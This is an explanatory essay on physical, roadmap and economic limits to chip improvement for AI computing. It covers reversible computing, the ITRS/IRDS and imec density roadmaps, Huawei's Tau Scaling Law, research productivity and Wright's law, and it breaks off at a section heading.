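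Stacking layers of transistors raises the limit on density, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left it out of their forecast. Stacking helps much less with energy use. Shorter wires help, but every layer adds heat that has to escape through the same surface. The gain in speed is also limited, because signals take time to travel. Markov cites a proof that, however many processors share the work, a computation of T steps takes time proportional to at least the cube root of T on a flat chip and the fourth root in three dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps would take at least as long as 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in three dimensions, but the full gain would require an unlimited number of layers.

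**Reversible computing** is the only one of the four that could get below Landauer's bound. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it doesn't have to erase anything, and it recovers most of the energy in its signals instead of turning it into heat. The savings depend on changing the voltages gradually. Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two slow chips can then do the work of one fast chip using half the power.

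Buying more hardware to save electricity makes little sense at current prices. At Ho and colleagues' costs for an H100, it would add $30,000 of hardware to save $1,500 of electricity over five years. It becomes attractive if hardware gets much cheaper or if a data center cannot get more power. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. That equals about one year of efficiency gains at the current rate. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept, not commercial products.

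### Which limits have held?

Engineers have often passed supposed limits. Optical lithography outlasted decades of predictions of its end, and FinFETs kept leakage under control. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues that claimed limits on transistors often greatly understate how small and dense they could become. This is a good reason to distrust any predicted end to scaling based on transistor size alone. Yet forecasters have also overlooked real obstacles. Markov recalls that the industry once expected 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometer node, but actual chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

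People usually reply that thermodynamic limits are different, and the record supports this. Nobody has found a way to erase a bit with less energy than Landauer's minimum. Markov describes superconducting circuits that used less energy than that per operation, but they did so by being reversible, which doesn't violate the limit. However, Landauer's limit is still a factor of 100,000 away and has little bearing on the next decade.

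The ceiling for conventional chips lies between these cases, because Ho and colleagues started from Landauer's bound and added engineering judgments about wires, voltages and overhead. Engineers may well prove some of those judgments wrong. But if the true ceiling is ten times higher, the latest date for the bend moves only from 2038 to 2045. Even if chips could reach Landauer's bound, 250 times above their estimate, that would add about 16 years, and the trend would still have to bend by the mid-2050s unless reversible computing became practical.

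## Are the chip industry's scaling roadmaps phasing out?

Physical limits set only the latest dates by which progress in chips must slow. For the years before then, the industry publishes its own forecasts in scaling roadmaps, which are dated plans, shared by chip makers and their suppliers, for how small and dense future transistors will be. The industry still publishes new roadmaps, including one from 2026 that runs to 2041. But the sizes in that roadmap imply that the density of logic circuits will double only every seven to eight years, whereas under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

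### Coordinating hundreds of suppliers

To move to a new generation of chips, a chip maker needs lithography machines, masks, chemicals and measuring instruments that other companies take years to develop. A roadmap gives all of these companies the same dates, which lowers the risk that a supplier finishes two years early and has no buyers, or two years late and delays everyone else. Fanatical Futurist's *The death and rebirth of Moore's law* (2016), which reprints an article from the journal Nature, largely credits the roadmap for computing's exponential pace since the 1990s.

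A roadmap therefore partly brings about what it predicts. Paolo Gargini, who worked on technology strategy at Intel and chairs today's international roadmap, gives an example in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023). In 1971 Carver Mead of Caltech calculated that once the insulator under a transistor's gate thinned to about 5 nanometers, too much current would leak through it. Twenty years later Gordon Moore began asking what the industry would do about this, but no company wanted to take it on. If the trend had continued, the insulator would have shrunk to nothing by 2005.

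The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), founded in 1998, set out which changes transistors needed and when. Governments paid for much of the research. Sematech, the American industry's research consortium, declined to build prototypes, so imec, a research center in Belgium, built them. Strained silicon, which carries current faster, went into production in 2003, a new insulator with a metal gate in 2007, and fin-shaped transistors in 2011. Gargini, who has an interest in giving roadmaps the credit, writes that these arrived as the ITRS had scheduled. Even so, the example shows a shared plan getting companies to work on a problem that each had left to the others.

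A correct roadmap forecast is therefore weak evidence that the trend would have continued without the roadmap. A forecast can also fail because suppliers stop believing in its date and stop spending money to meet it, as might have happened with optical lithography.

Companies may also treat the dates as targets to beat. The 1999 edition of the ITRS projected that transistor gates would shrink to a length of 25 nanometers in about 2013. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 2001 edition moved that date up to 2007, partly because manufacturers had learned to trim gates narrower than they could print them.

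### From a national plan to the IRDS

The American chip industry wrote its first roadmap in 1991. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998 to create the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which continued until 2015. By 2011, according to Gargini, some people thought the industry no longer needed the ITRS. Companies such as Apple and Qualcomm were designing their own chips and paying contract manufacturers to make them. These companies cared about complete products, while the ITRS had focused on transistors and factories.

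The organizers responded by widening the roadmap's scope. According to Semiconductor Digest, they replaced 17 working groups with seven teams for the last edition. Only one team, More Moore, focused mainly on making circuits smaller and denser. In May 2016 the engineering association IEEE took over the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which looks 15 years ahead.

The name change coincided with gloomy forecasts. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (2016) reported, citing Nature, that the last ITRS would be the first edition to acknowledge that Moore's law was nearing its end. According to MIT Technology Review, that edition predicted that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical.

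The series has continued, and the IRDS website lists a 2025 Update as the newest release, following a full edition in 2024. The 2024 edition still has chapters on More Moore and lithography, alongside others on packaging, autonomous machines and the environmental footprint of factories. IEEE scheduled annual updates from the roadmap's teams, including More Moore, for a workshop in Granada in May 2026, according to the agenda in *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2026).

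The industry is writing at least as many roadmaps as before, but a growing share of them deal with how to combine chips. For example, Semicon Leaders Asia's *Semiconductor Research Corporation Unveils MAPT Roadmap 2.0* (2025) describes a plan for advanced packaging and stacked chips, to which more than 370 experts at 132 organizations contributed.

### How accurate were past roadmaps?

Clock speed was the ITRS's worst failure. Kahng (2002) reproduces the 2001 edition's targets, which were 11.5 gigahertz in 2010, 19.3 in 2013 and 28.8 in 2016. Gargini explains that heat kept processors from going beyond 5 or 6 gigahertz, so the 2016 target was about five times too high.

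Short-range targets were more accurate. The 1999 edition called for 2.1 gigahertz in 2001, and Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that chip makers were reaching it. The roadmap's committees were slow to respond when the trend broke. Intel ran into the heat limit in 2003, but *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comparison of ITRS editions, finds that the committees did not add power to their reasons for slower clock growth until 2007.

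The same 2001 edition was much more accurate on wire spacing. The industry originally measured a process node by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the tightest layer of the chip. The 2001 targets were 45 nanometers in 2010, 32 in 2013 and 22 in 2016, a fall of about 30% every three years. At that pace, the half-pitch would have reached about 11 nanometers in 2022. Gargini put the most advanced chips of 2023 at about 12 nanometers by the same definition, although companies were selling them as "3-nanometer" chips. Over two decades, line spacing stayed within about a year or two of the 2001 schedule, while clock speed fell far behind. One likely reason is that suppliers of lithography equipment could work directly on making lines finer, but no single supplier's product could make the clock faster.

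Roadmaps have also given dates for the end of conventional scaling, in which everything on a flat chip gets smaller. The most useful measure of this scaling is the contacted poly pitch (CPP), the distance from one transistor gate to the next.

| Roadmap | End of conventional scaling | Smallest CPP |
|---|---|---|
| ITRS, 2015 edition | 2021 | |
| IRDS, 2016 edition | About 2024 | 24 nanometers |
| IRDS, 2020 edition | Levels off about 2028, ends after 2031 | 38 nanometers |

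The IRDS white paper *More Moore* (2016) came out in March 2017. It projected that chip makers would keep shrinking gate spacing, wire spacing and cell height together until about 2024, then stack circuits because there would be no room left for the metal contacts between gates (Merritt, 2017, *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*).

Two years after that date, gates are still 45 to 50 nanometers apart, about twice the minimum the IRDS predicted. Its timing looks more accurate, since gate spacing has stalled roughly on schedule. TSMC, the largest foundry, began volume production of its N3 process in 2023 with a gate spacing of 45 nanometers, and Intel's newer 18A process has a spacing of 50. Cells have continued to shrink in other ways, so the forecast was wrong if "the end of scaling" means that density stops rising.

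The 24-nanometer figure appears to have relied on vertical transistors. The IRDS allowed 12 nanometers for the gate's length and 11 for the contact, which leaves only 1 nanometer for insulation in an ordinary layout. These dimensions fit only if the transistor stands upright, so that its gate length takes up height instead of width. The white paper projected that vertical transistors would appear around 2021. By the IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), they had become an option for specialized uses, and the minimum CPP had risen to 38 nanometers.

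Over four years, the expected end date slipped by four years. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Mark Bohr of Intel joking about this pattern: "The end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away." However, in 2020 the IRDS expected less from each new generation than it had in 2016.

| Target for each new generation | 2016 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 30% higher | Over 15% higher |
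| Energy per switch | Over 50% lower | Over 30% lower |
| Area | Over 50% smaller | Over 30% smaller |
| Cost of a chip with the same circuits | 30 to 35% lower | 15% lower |

With a new generation every two to three years, a 50% cut in area doubles density in two to three years, while a 30% cut doubles it in about four to six. The expected rate of progress had therefore roughly halved, although judged by the end date alone, the outlook seemed to be improving. By 2020 the IRDS no longer expected clocks to speed up much either, forecasting 3.1 gigahertz in 2020, 3.5 in 2025 and 2.9 in 2034.

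### Imec's roadmap to 2038

The most detailed public forecast now comes from imec, which develops future processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and the lithography company ASML. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains the roadmap that imec's chief executive presented in May 2026. The roadmap runs from today's N2 process node to A2 in 2041 and gives two sizes that can be measured on the chip for each node up to A3.

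Designers build logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors each. All the cells in a library have the same height, and the CPP largely sets their width. CPP times cell height is the area of the basic unit from which cells are made, and density is inversely proportional to that area. The table's sizes and dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

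| Node | Expected date | CPP (nanometers) | Cell height (nanometers) | Area (square nanometers) | Density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025–26 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.25 |

Density rises 3.25-fold in about 13 years, which gives a doubling time of

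13 × ln 2 / ln 3.25 = 7.6 years

If N2 dates from 2025 and A3 arrives early in 2038, the span is closer to 12 years and density doubles about every seven years. Doubling every two years would raise density about 90-fold in 13 years.

Cell height contributes much more than gate spacing. Engineers measure height in tracks, each of which has room for one horizontal wire. A cell at N2 is 6 tracks high, and one at A3 is 3 tracks high. Dividing the height by the number of tracks gives a wire spacing of 22 nanometers at N2 and about 17 at A3. The increase in density is therefore the product of three changes:

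1.23 (closer gates) × 1.32 (closer wires) × 2 (fewer tracks) = 3.25

Slightly more than half of the improvement, on a log scale, comes from cells that need fewer tracks. This contribution has a foreseeable limit, like the "cleverness" that Moore saw running out in 1975. Repeating the gain after A3 would require cells 1.5 tracks high, which would leave hardly any room for wires.

Imec's figures describe what its researchers think will be possible, so products may have larger cells. Intel's 18A, for example, belongs to the N2 generation, but its densest cells take up 26% more area than imec's figure for N2. They are 160 nanometers high, with a CPP of 50 nanometers.

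### Why density can rise while gates stay the same distance apart

In imec's roadmap, CPP stays at 42 nanometers from A10 in about 2030 until after A5 in about 2036. imec still expects density to increase by more than half in that period, because chip makers would stack transistors in pairs.

Logic circuits use two kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is low. In an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, the gates of one n-type and one p-type transistor share an input. The n-type transistor connects the output to ground when the input is high, and the p-type transistor connects it to the power supply when the input is low. Today's cells put the p-type transistors in one row and the n-type transistors in another, so each cell must be tall enough to fit both rows and the gap between them.

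A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one type of transistor, n-type or p-type, directly above the other. The two rows then occupy the same area with no gap between them, so the cell can be much shorter. Its width and CPP, the spacing between gates, do not change, because each gate still needs contacts on either side. Intel's experiments shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, according to Always Be Curious. In imec's figures, cell height falls by 49% between A10, the last node with ordinary transistors, and A3.

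The two main ways to build a CFET are to make both layers on one wafer, the disk of silicon on which chips are made, or to make them on separate wafers and bond these together. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* explains that using a single wafer can in theory take fewer steps, but makes it harder to get good performance from both layers. Bonding allows different materials in each layer but adds a critical step. Further ahead, imec expects channels made from sheets only a few atoms thick.

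In a CFET, contacts to the lower transistor must run down deep, narrow holes, which raises their resistance and slows the circuit. Imec seems to regard CFETs as practical only if power arrives through the back of the chip, leaving the front free for signals. According to Tom's Hardware, manufacturers may skip CFETs at A7 because the CPP is the same as at A10.

CFETs have already been delayed. In 2020 the IRDS projected that manufacturers could stack the two transistor types in 2028, but imec now projects 2033. If A3 slipped by another five years, density would double only every 10 to 11 years. If CFETs never became economical, most of the progress imec expects after 2031 would have to come from other sources.

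### What cell area leaves out

Cell area describes logic, but much of an AI chip is memory. The IRDS noted that on-chip memory cells were already shrinking more slowly by 2020, so the density of a whole chip may rise more slowly than the table suggests.

Stacking chips can increase transistor density even if cells don't shrink, because two layers of logic put twice as many transistors above each square millimeter. Imec plans to split a processor into several layers, making the dense logic on the newest process and the memory, power circuits and connections on cheaper ones. Its roadmap also moves memory into the interposer, the base that connects the chips in a package. Memory density there rises from about 40 megabits per square millimeter at N2 to 300 at A2, and data transfer to and from this memory rises 200-fold between A14 and A2. AI chips often wait for data, so these memory changes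 could improve performance more than denser logic would.

Packaging can also keep the number of transistors rising quickly. In 2022 Intel set out to reach a trillion transistors by 2030, partly by packing more silicon into each product. Nvidia's Rubin (2026) has 336 billion, so reaching a trillion by 2030 would mean doubling every two and a half years. That would be close to the pace of Moore's law, counting transistors per package.

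Heat limits how much computing power chips can gain from stacking transistors, because the layers share the same surface for cooling. The 2020 IRDS forecast projected that chips could run at 2.9 gigahertz in 2034, but would average only 0.8 gigahertz if heat per square millimeter stayed the same. Four times as many transistors running at a quarter of the speed perform no more operations per second, unless designers also reduce the switching each operation needs.

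### Company plans and Huawei's proposal

TSMC and Intel have both announced processes for the A14 generation, which makes it the first point on imec's roadmap that forecasters can check. TSMC plans to start high-volume manufacturing in late 2028, so large quantities should follow in 2029. Tom's Hardware describes a similar schedule for Intel's 14A. Intel intends to use lithography machines with a higher numerical aperture (High-NA), as imec expects at this node, but TSMC plans to do without them.

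Chip makers now introduce an entirely new process about every three years, with yearly improvements in between. TSMC, for example, introduced versions of its N3 process in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Plans can also change late in development. Intel canceled its 20A process, due in 2024, and moved on to 18A.

In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, proposed judging chip progress by circuit response time instead of transistor size. She called this the Tau Scaling Law, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei presents Tau Scaling Law for transistor density and system performance* (2026). Tau (τ) is the usual symbol for a circuit's response time, which depends on its resistance and capacitance. In a plain wire both grow with length, so the delay grows roughly with the square of the length. Halving a wire's length cuts its delay to about a quarter, even if the transistors at each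 end stay the same size.

Huawei's main method, LogicFolding, stacks circuits vertically to shorten the wires between them. Huawei said its Kirin phone chips planned for autumn 2026 would be the first to use it. TechRadar's *The end of Moore's Law?* reports that the company expects its best designs to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. That would be about two to three years after TSMC's A14. But bne IntelliNews' *Tau Scaling Law* points out that Huawei aims to reach equivalent density through stacking and better design, not by printing equally fine features. Two stacked layers can match the density of one finer layer, but both layers of silicon still have to be processed.

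Huawei has a practical reason to change the measure, since sanctions limit its access to the best lithography machines. Sinolytics' *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law reframes chip scaling beyond nodes* describes the law as a new name for established packaging and design practices. The industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson agrees in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) that little about it is new. The proposal is better understood as a plan for progress without the best lithography machines than as a law, because it has no long record that forecasters could extend.

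### Fading, or measuring something else?

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, and in the same month Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said it was "alive and well". Both had commercial reasons for their claims. Nvidia sells chips whose performance depends heavily on design, while Intel was trying to win customers for its factories.

The case that scaling roadmaps are fading is based on the roadmaps' own figures. Over ten years, the density doubling time they imply has risen from two or three years to seven or eight. The comparison is imperfect because the IRDS figures are targets for chip area and the imec figures are cell sizes, but the increase is too large to be explained by that mismatch. Gate spacing, which used to shrink with every generation, is now almost fixed.

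The other view is that roadmaps have changed to track the areas where progress now happens. John Paul Strachan, an organizer of the 2025 International Electron Devices Meeting, told EMSNow that Moore's law had changed from a race to shrink transistors into "engineering in multiple dimensions", meaning stacked transistors, new materials and new designs. The measures that roadmaps have added, such as data transfer and packaging density, matter for AI. But an industry can always find some measure that is still improving, and if "Moore's law" can mean any of them, it is impossible to disprove.

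The evidence supports both views because they concern different quantities. Conventional shrinking is ending, but progress by other means continues. It is less certain whether roadmaps can still coordinate that progress as well as they coordinated lithography. Tom's Hardware doubts that imec's plan to optimize whole systems will be easy to execute, since different companies develop logic, memory and cooling. No single measurement gives them all a common target the way line width did.

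For AI forecasts, the roadmaps mainly show that smaller cells can sustain only a small part of the recent growth in price-performance. If price-performance kept rising by 49% a year, it would grow nearly 180-fold in the 13 years from N2 to A3. Smaller cells would contribute at most a factor of 3.25, and less if silicon became more expensive per square millimeter. The remaining factor of about 55 would have to come from better chip designs, simpler arithmetic, faster memory, cheaper manufacturing or lower profit margins.

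## Can more money keep chips improving?

For decades, chip companies have responded to harder engineering problems by hiring more researchers and buying better machines. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose about 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. More money has therefore kept chips improving, but spending had to grow exponentially to maintain that pace. Spending on better chips is separate from spending on more chips, although some of what customers pay for chips funds research.

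### The cost of staying at the frontier

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the price of a new chip factory doubles about every four years. According to Gargini, factories passed $1 billion in the era of 300-millimeter wafers, which began around 2001. In 2024 TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. These figures imply that the price doubled about every five years, slightly slower than Rock's law, though factories have also become larger. A single High-NA lithography machine from ASML costs around $380 million.

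Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive, if density rises fast enough. Suppose that factory prices double every five years and each factory processes the same number of wafers. If density doubles every two years, the factory cost per transistor halves about every three years. But if density doubles only every 7.6 years, as imec's roadmap implies, the factory cost per transistor rises by about 5% a year. Chip makers would then have to process more wafers per factory, or use each factory for longer, to keep the cost from rising.

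These prices have driven most companies out of advanced chipmaking. About two dozen could make the most advanced chips of the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make today's. Each can spread its research costs over more sales, but the industry now tries fewer approaches at once, and a dominant manufacturer can keep more of the gains as profit.

People in the industry disagree about whether the cost per transistor is still falling. Under the IRDS's 2020 targets, each new generation would cut a chip's area by 30% but its cost by only 15%, so a square millimeter of silicon would become about 21% more expensive. A 15% cut per generation would halve the cost of a transistor every 9 to 13 years, compared with every 1.4 years in Farmer and Lafond's historical data. Milind Shah of Google argued in 2023 that the cost had not fallen at all since the 28-nanometer node, about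 a decade earlier. Intel had said in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling. Both could be right, because a manufacturer's costs can fall without lowering the prices it charges customers.

### How much research a doubling takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. They split progress into two factors:

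growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Bloom and colleagues used the growth rate of transistors per chip, which they took as a steady 35% a year on a log scale, equal to a doubling every two years. To measure research effort, they added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with college degrees. The result is roughly the number of researchers that the money could have hired. Dividing by income removes the effect of rising salaries and gives less weight to less able researchers if they are paid less.

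Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18. That is a decline of 6.8% a year, or a halving every ten years. The size of the increase in effort depends on which research is counted.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each company's R&D, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold |
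| All R&D at chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold |

The Intel figure is misleading because Intel was a young company in 1971, with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Its growth mostly reflects work that moved to Intel from other companies. The other estimates all show a large increase, but its size is quite uncertain.

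### What if research budgets grow more slowly?

Bloom and colleagues also offer a model in which progress gets harder as chips improve:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the number of transistors per chip, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research productivity falls as A rises. Since productivity fell by about 7% a year while A grew by 35%, β is 7/35, or 0.2. For A to keep growing at a constant rate, effort must grow at β times that rate. Effort grew by 7% a year, which is 0.2 times the 35% growth of Moore's law.

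If effort grew by only 3.5% a year, the growth of A would eventually fall to 17.5% a year and the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four. The full slowdown would take many years, because the model implies that A^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far, and one year's budget adds little to that total. Wright's law similarly relates cost to all the units made so far.

| Growth of research effort | Increase in transistors per chip after 10 years | After 20 years | Doubling time after 20 years |
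|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year, as before | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 2 years |
| 3.5% a year | 20-fold | 243-fold | 3 years |
| None | 14-fold | 77-fold | 4.8 years |

Chips would keep improving even if research effort stopped growing, because a constant number of researchers still makes discoveries. Cutting the research budget would slow progress sooner than holding it constant. If companies halved their research effort, the growth rate would halve at once.

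In the model, a funding increase that suddenly and permanently doubled research effort would speed up progress at first, but the doubling time would gradually return to two years. The industry would end up about ten years ahead of its old schedule, since effort was already doubling every ten years. Even that is optimistic, because doubling research within a single year could duplicate work and draw in less talented people, as Bloom and colleagues note.

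I would not use these numbers to forecast the next twenty years. The model has no physical limit, and β comes from a period when the trend held. Imec's roadmap projects that logic density will grow only about a quarter as fast as Moore's law, and there is little sign that the industry is spending less on research. Density and transistors per chip are different quantities, but the gap suggests that returns to research on shrinking have fallen faster than β = 0.2 implies.

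### Has research really become less productive?

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces exponential growth. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues consider a definition in which each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Research productivity would then have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also questions why exponential growth should be the default. It estimates that chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and finds it unsurprising that doubling density again takes more researchers than the first doubling did.

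This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but it matters little for forecasting computing. A forecaster wants to know what the next doubling will cost, and that cost is the same whether the doubling counts as one idea or 32 million.

The measurement of effort is a more serious problem. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise into a fall by half:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise to 8-fold, as in Bloom and colleagues' own patent-weighted estimate.
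- If half of recent semiconductor patents concern other products, such as solar cells and sensors, it falls to 4-fold.
- If talented people have left for fields such as software, so that the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas, effective effort has not risen at all.
- If older, more bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to develop an idea, effective effort has halved.

Only the first adjustment comes from data on the companies' patents. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. The talent adjustment may double-count, since less talented researchers should already count for less if they earn less. But the exercise shows that the 18-fold figure is imprecise. It also raises the possibility that some of the decline comes from badly run companies, which new competitors could replace,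 rather than from harder problems.

The blog Nintil checked whether Intel's large research budget explained the result by repeating the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, which make chips or tools but don't design processors. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Nintil notes that the 8-fold rise matches the lowest estimate for the whole industry, but that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20. Effort therefore grew by over 10% a year, faster than in Bloom and colleagues' main estimate. Some of this growth reflects TSMC's rise from a small company to the largest foundry, the same problem that distorts the Intel figure.

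### Does making more chips make them cheaper?

Companies may also improve chips by producing more of them, because workers and engineers learn from experience. If so, spending on more chips would make later chips cheaper. People often read Wright's law this way. The economist Kenneth Arrow preferred explanations based on experience to trends over time. *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics* quotes his 1962 complaint that "trend projections are basically a confession of ignorance" and give governments nothing to act on.

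But the correlation between production and cost does not show that production lowers cost. Lower prices lead people to buy more, so falling costs may instead be raising production. Costs can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as advances in another industry. Statisticians would normally separate these influences by including both cumulative production and time in the analysis, but Sahal explained that the two fit about equally well when production grows exponentially. Small changes in the data can then greatly change how much of the fall in cost is attributed to each. This probably explains why Nordhaus's mixture of Wright's law and time gave erratic forecasts in Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts.

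William Nordhaus showed in 2014 how far the usual estimate can mislead. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model with two equations, one for cost and one for demand:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Q = D₀ × c^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Here c is unit cost, Z is cumulative production and Q is yearly production. The true effect of experience is b, and a is the rate at which cost would fall without any experience. Demand grows at rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If someone fits Wright's law to data from this model, the estimated effect of experience is

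(a + bd) / (d + aε)

This equals b only if a is zero. Suppose experience has no effect at all (b = 0), cost falls by 5% a year anyway, demand grows by 10% a year, and ε is 1. The formula gives 0.05/0.15, or one third, so cost appears to fall by 21% with every doubling of production. A government that subsidized production on this evidence would get more units, but cost would fall no faster.

### Evidence from wartime factories

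To measure how production experience affects cost, researchers need a case in which production changed for reasons other than cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces bought what they needed for battle, and price was a minor concern. By March 1942, the criteria for awarding contracts put speed of delivery first and no longer included price. Production also rose and fell abruptly instead of growing exponentially, so the effect of experience was easier to separate from that of time.

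Ford began producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 cars a month in September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling even when production slowed. This suggests that accumulated experience, or simply the passage of time, mattered more than the current rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues analyzed three sets of data. The figures in the table come from the 2020 working paper.

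| Data | Number of series | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. The evidence is strongest for labor, where the effect of experience was similar across several ways of analyzing the data. For contract prices, the effect of experience was not statistically significant once they included time, and it disappeared when they let each branch have its own time trend. They had to estimate how many units factories had made before the war, but with any plausible estimate, time accounted for at most about 70% of the decline.

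The split is harder to apply to chips. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas chip makers keep introducing new ones. The study also lacked monthly data on research for each product, so some of the apparent effects of experience and time may come from research. "Experience" here includes anything that grows with production, even research paid for by sales, so the study can't show whether a chip company should spend additional money on factories or research.

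As a rough illustration, suppose time and cumulative production contributed equally to the past fall in transistor costs, and cumulative production then grew half as fast as before. Costs would fall about 42-fold per decade, compared with 148-fold under a pure time trend and 12-fold under Wright's law. Even with good evidence that production lowers costs, the forecast depends heavily on how much it lowers them.

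Some technologies have improved with no commercial production. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) traces the progress of 13 of them to R&D that created new materials, changed manufacturing processes or made features smaller. All three are ways to improve chips. The study shows that research can lower costs without experience from mass production, so it is risky to assume that more chip sales will automatically lead to better chips. It cannot show how much production usually contributes, because Funk and Magee selected technologies that had improved before mass production.

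### What AI demand pays for

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that chips would keep improving only while enough customers wanted better ones, and that this demand would eventually run out. Demand has been essential from the start. Gargini recalls that after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government bought transistors at $150 each because they were much lighter than vacuum tubes. By 1960 the government accounted for nearly half the American semiconductor market. Its share fell to about 5% as other customers appeared and more than 40 new companies formed in the area that became Silicon Valley.

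Bloom and colleagues give a similar explanation for the rapid growth in chip research. Chips are useful in so many industries that companies found it worthwhile to keep paying for improvements even as each became harder to achieve. Tuomi was right that progress depends on demand, but new uses, most recently AI, have so far replaced the old ones.

AI has greatly increased chip companies' budgets. TSMC's capital expenditure rose from about $30 billion in 2024 to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company planned to spend $52 to $56 billion that year. Most of this pays for factories and equipment, so it mainly produces more chips, although some of it also brings newer processes into production. Nvidia's R&D spending is closer to what Bloom and colleagues measured. It grew by over 30%, from $12.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 to more than $17 billion in the next.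 That is far above the 7% annual growth that sustained Moore's law, but much of the money goes to chip design and software rather than smaller transistors, so it is more likely to improve price-performance than transistor density.

Research that depends on AI sales is also vulnerable to a fall in those sales. If AI companies stopped increasing their purchases but chip makers kept their research budgets steady, Bloom and colleagues' model suggests that chip progress would slow over many years. If chip makers cut research to protect their profits, progress would slow much sooner.

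AI may also make each researcher more productive. In 2022 Nvidia reported that an AI system had designed adders, the circuits that add numbers, with 25% less area than a leading commercial tool's designs at the same speed. Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. In 2024 Google reported that its AlphaChip system had arranged parts of its Trillium chip with 6.2% less wiring than its engineers' layouts. Igor Markov, whose work on computing limits appeared earlier, has disputed Google's research on this method and argued that existing software does better. He worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Google rejects his criticism.

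Both companies measured one step in designing a chip, and a 25% smaller adder makes the whole chip only slightly smaller. A one-time gain also speeds up progress only temporarily. In Bloom and colleagues' model, if research budgets stopped growing, AI would have to make chip researchers about 7% more productive every year to keep transistor counts doubling every two years.

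## How long can spending sustain the growth of AI computing?

Chip makers can afford larger research budgets because AI companies keep buying more chips. Those purchases also increase AI computing power, even if the chips don't improve. Companies plan to increase spending greatly through 2027, but spending can't grow much faster than the world economy for long. Once it levels off, the computing power bought each year would take about two years to double, compared with nine months now.

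### Two early forecasts based on budgets

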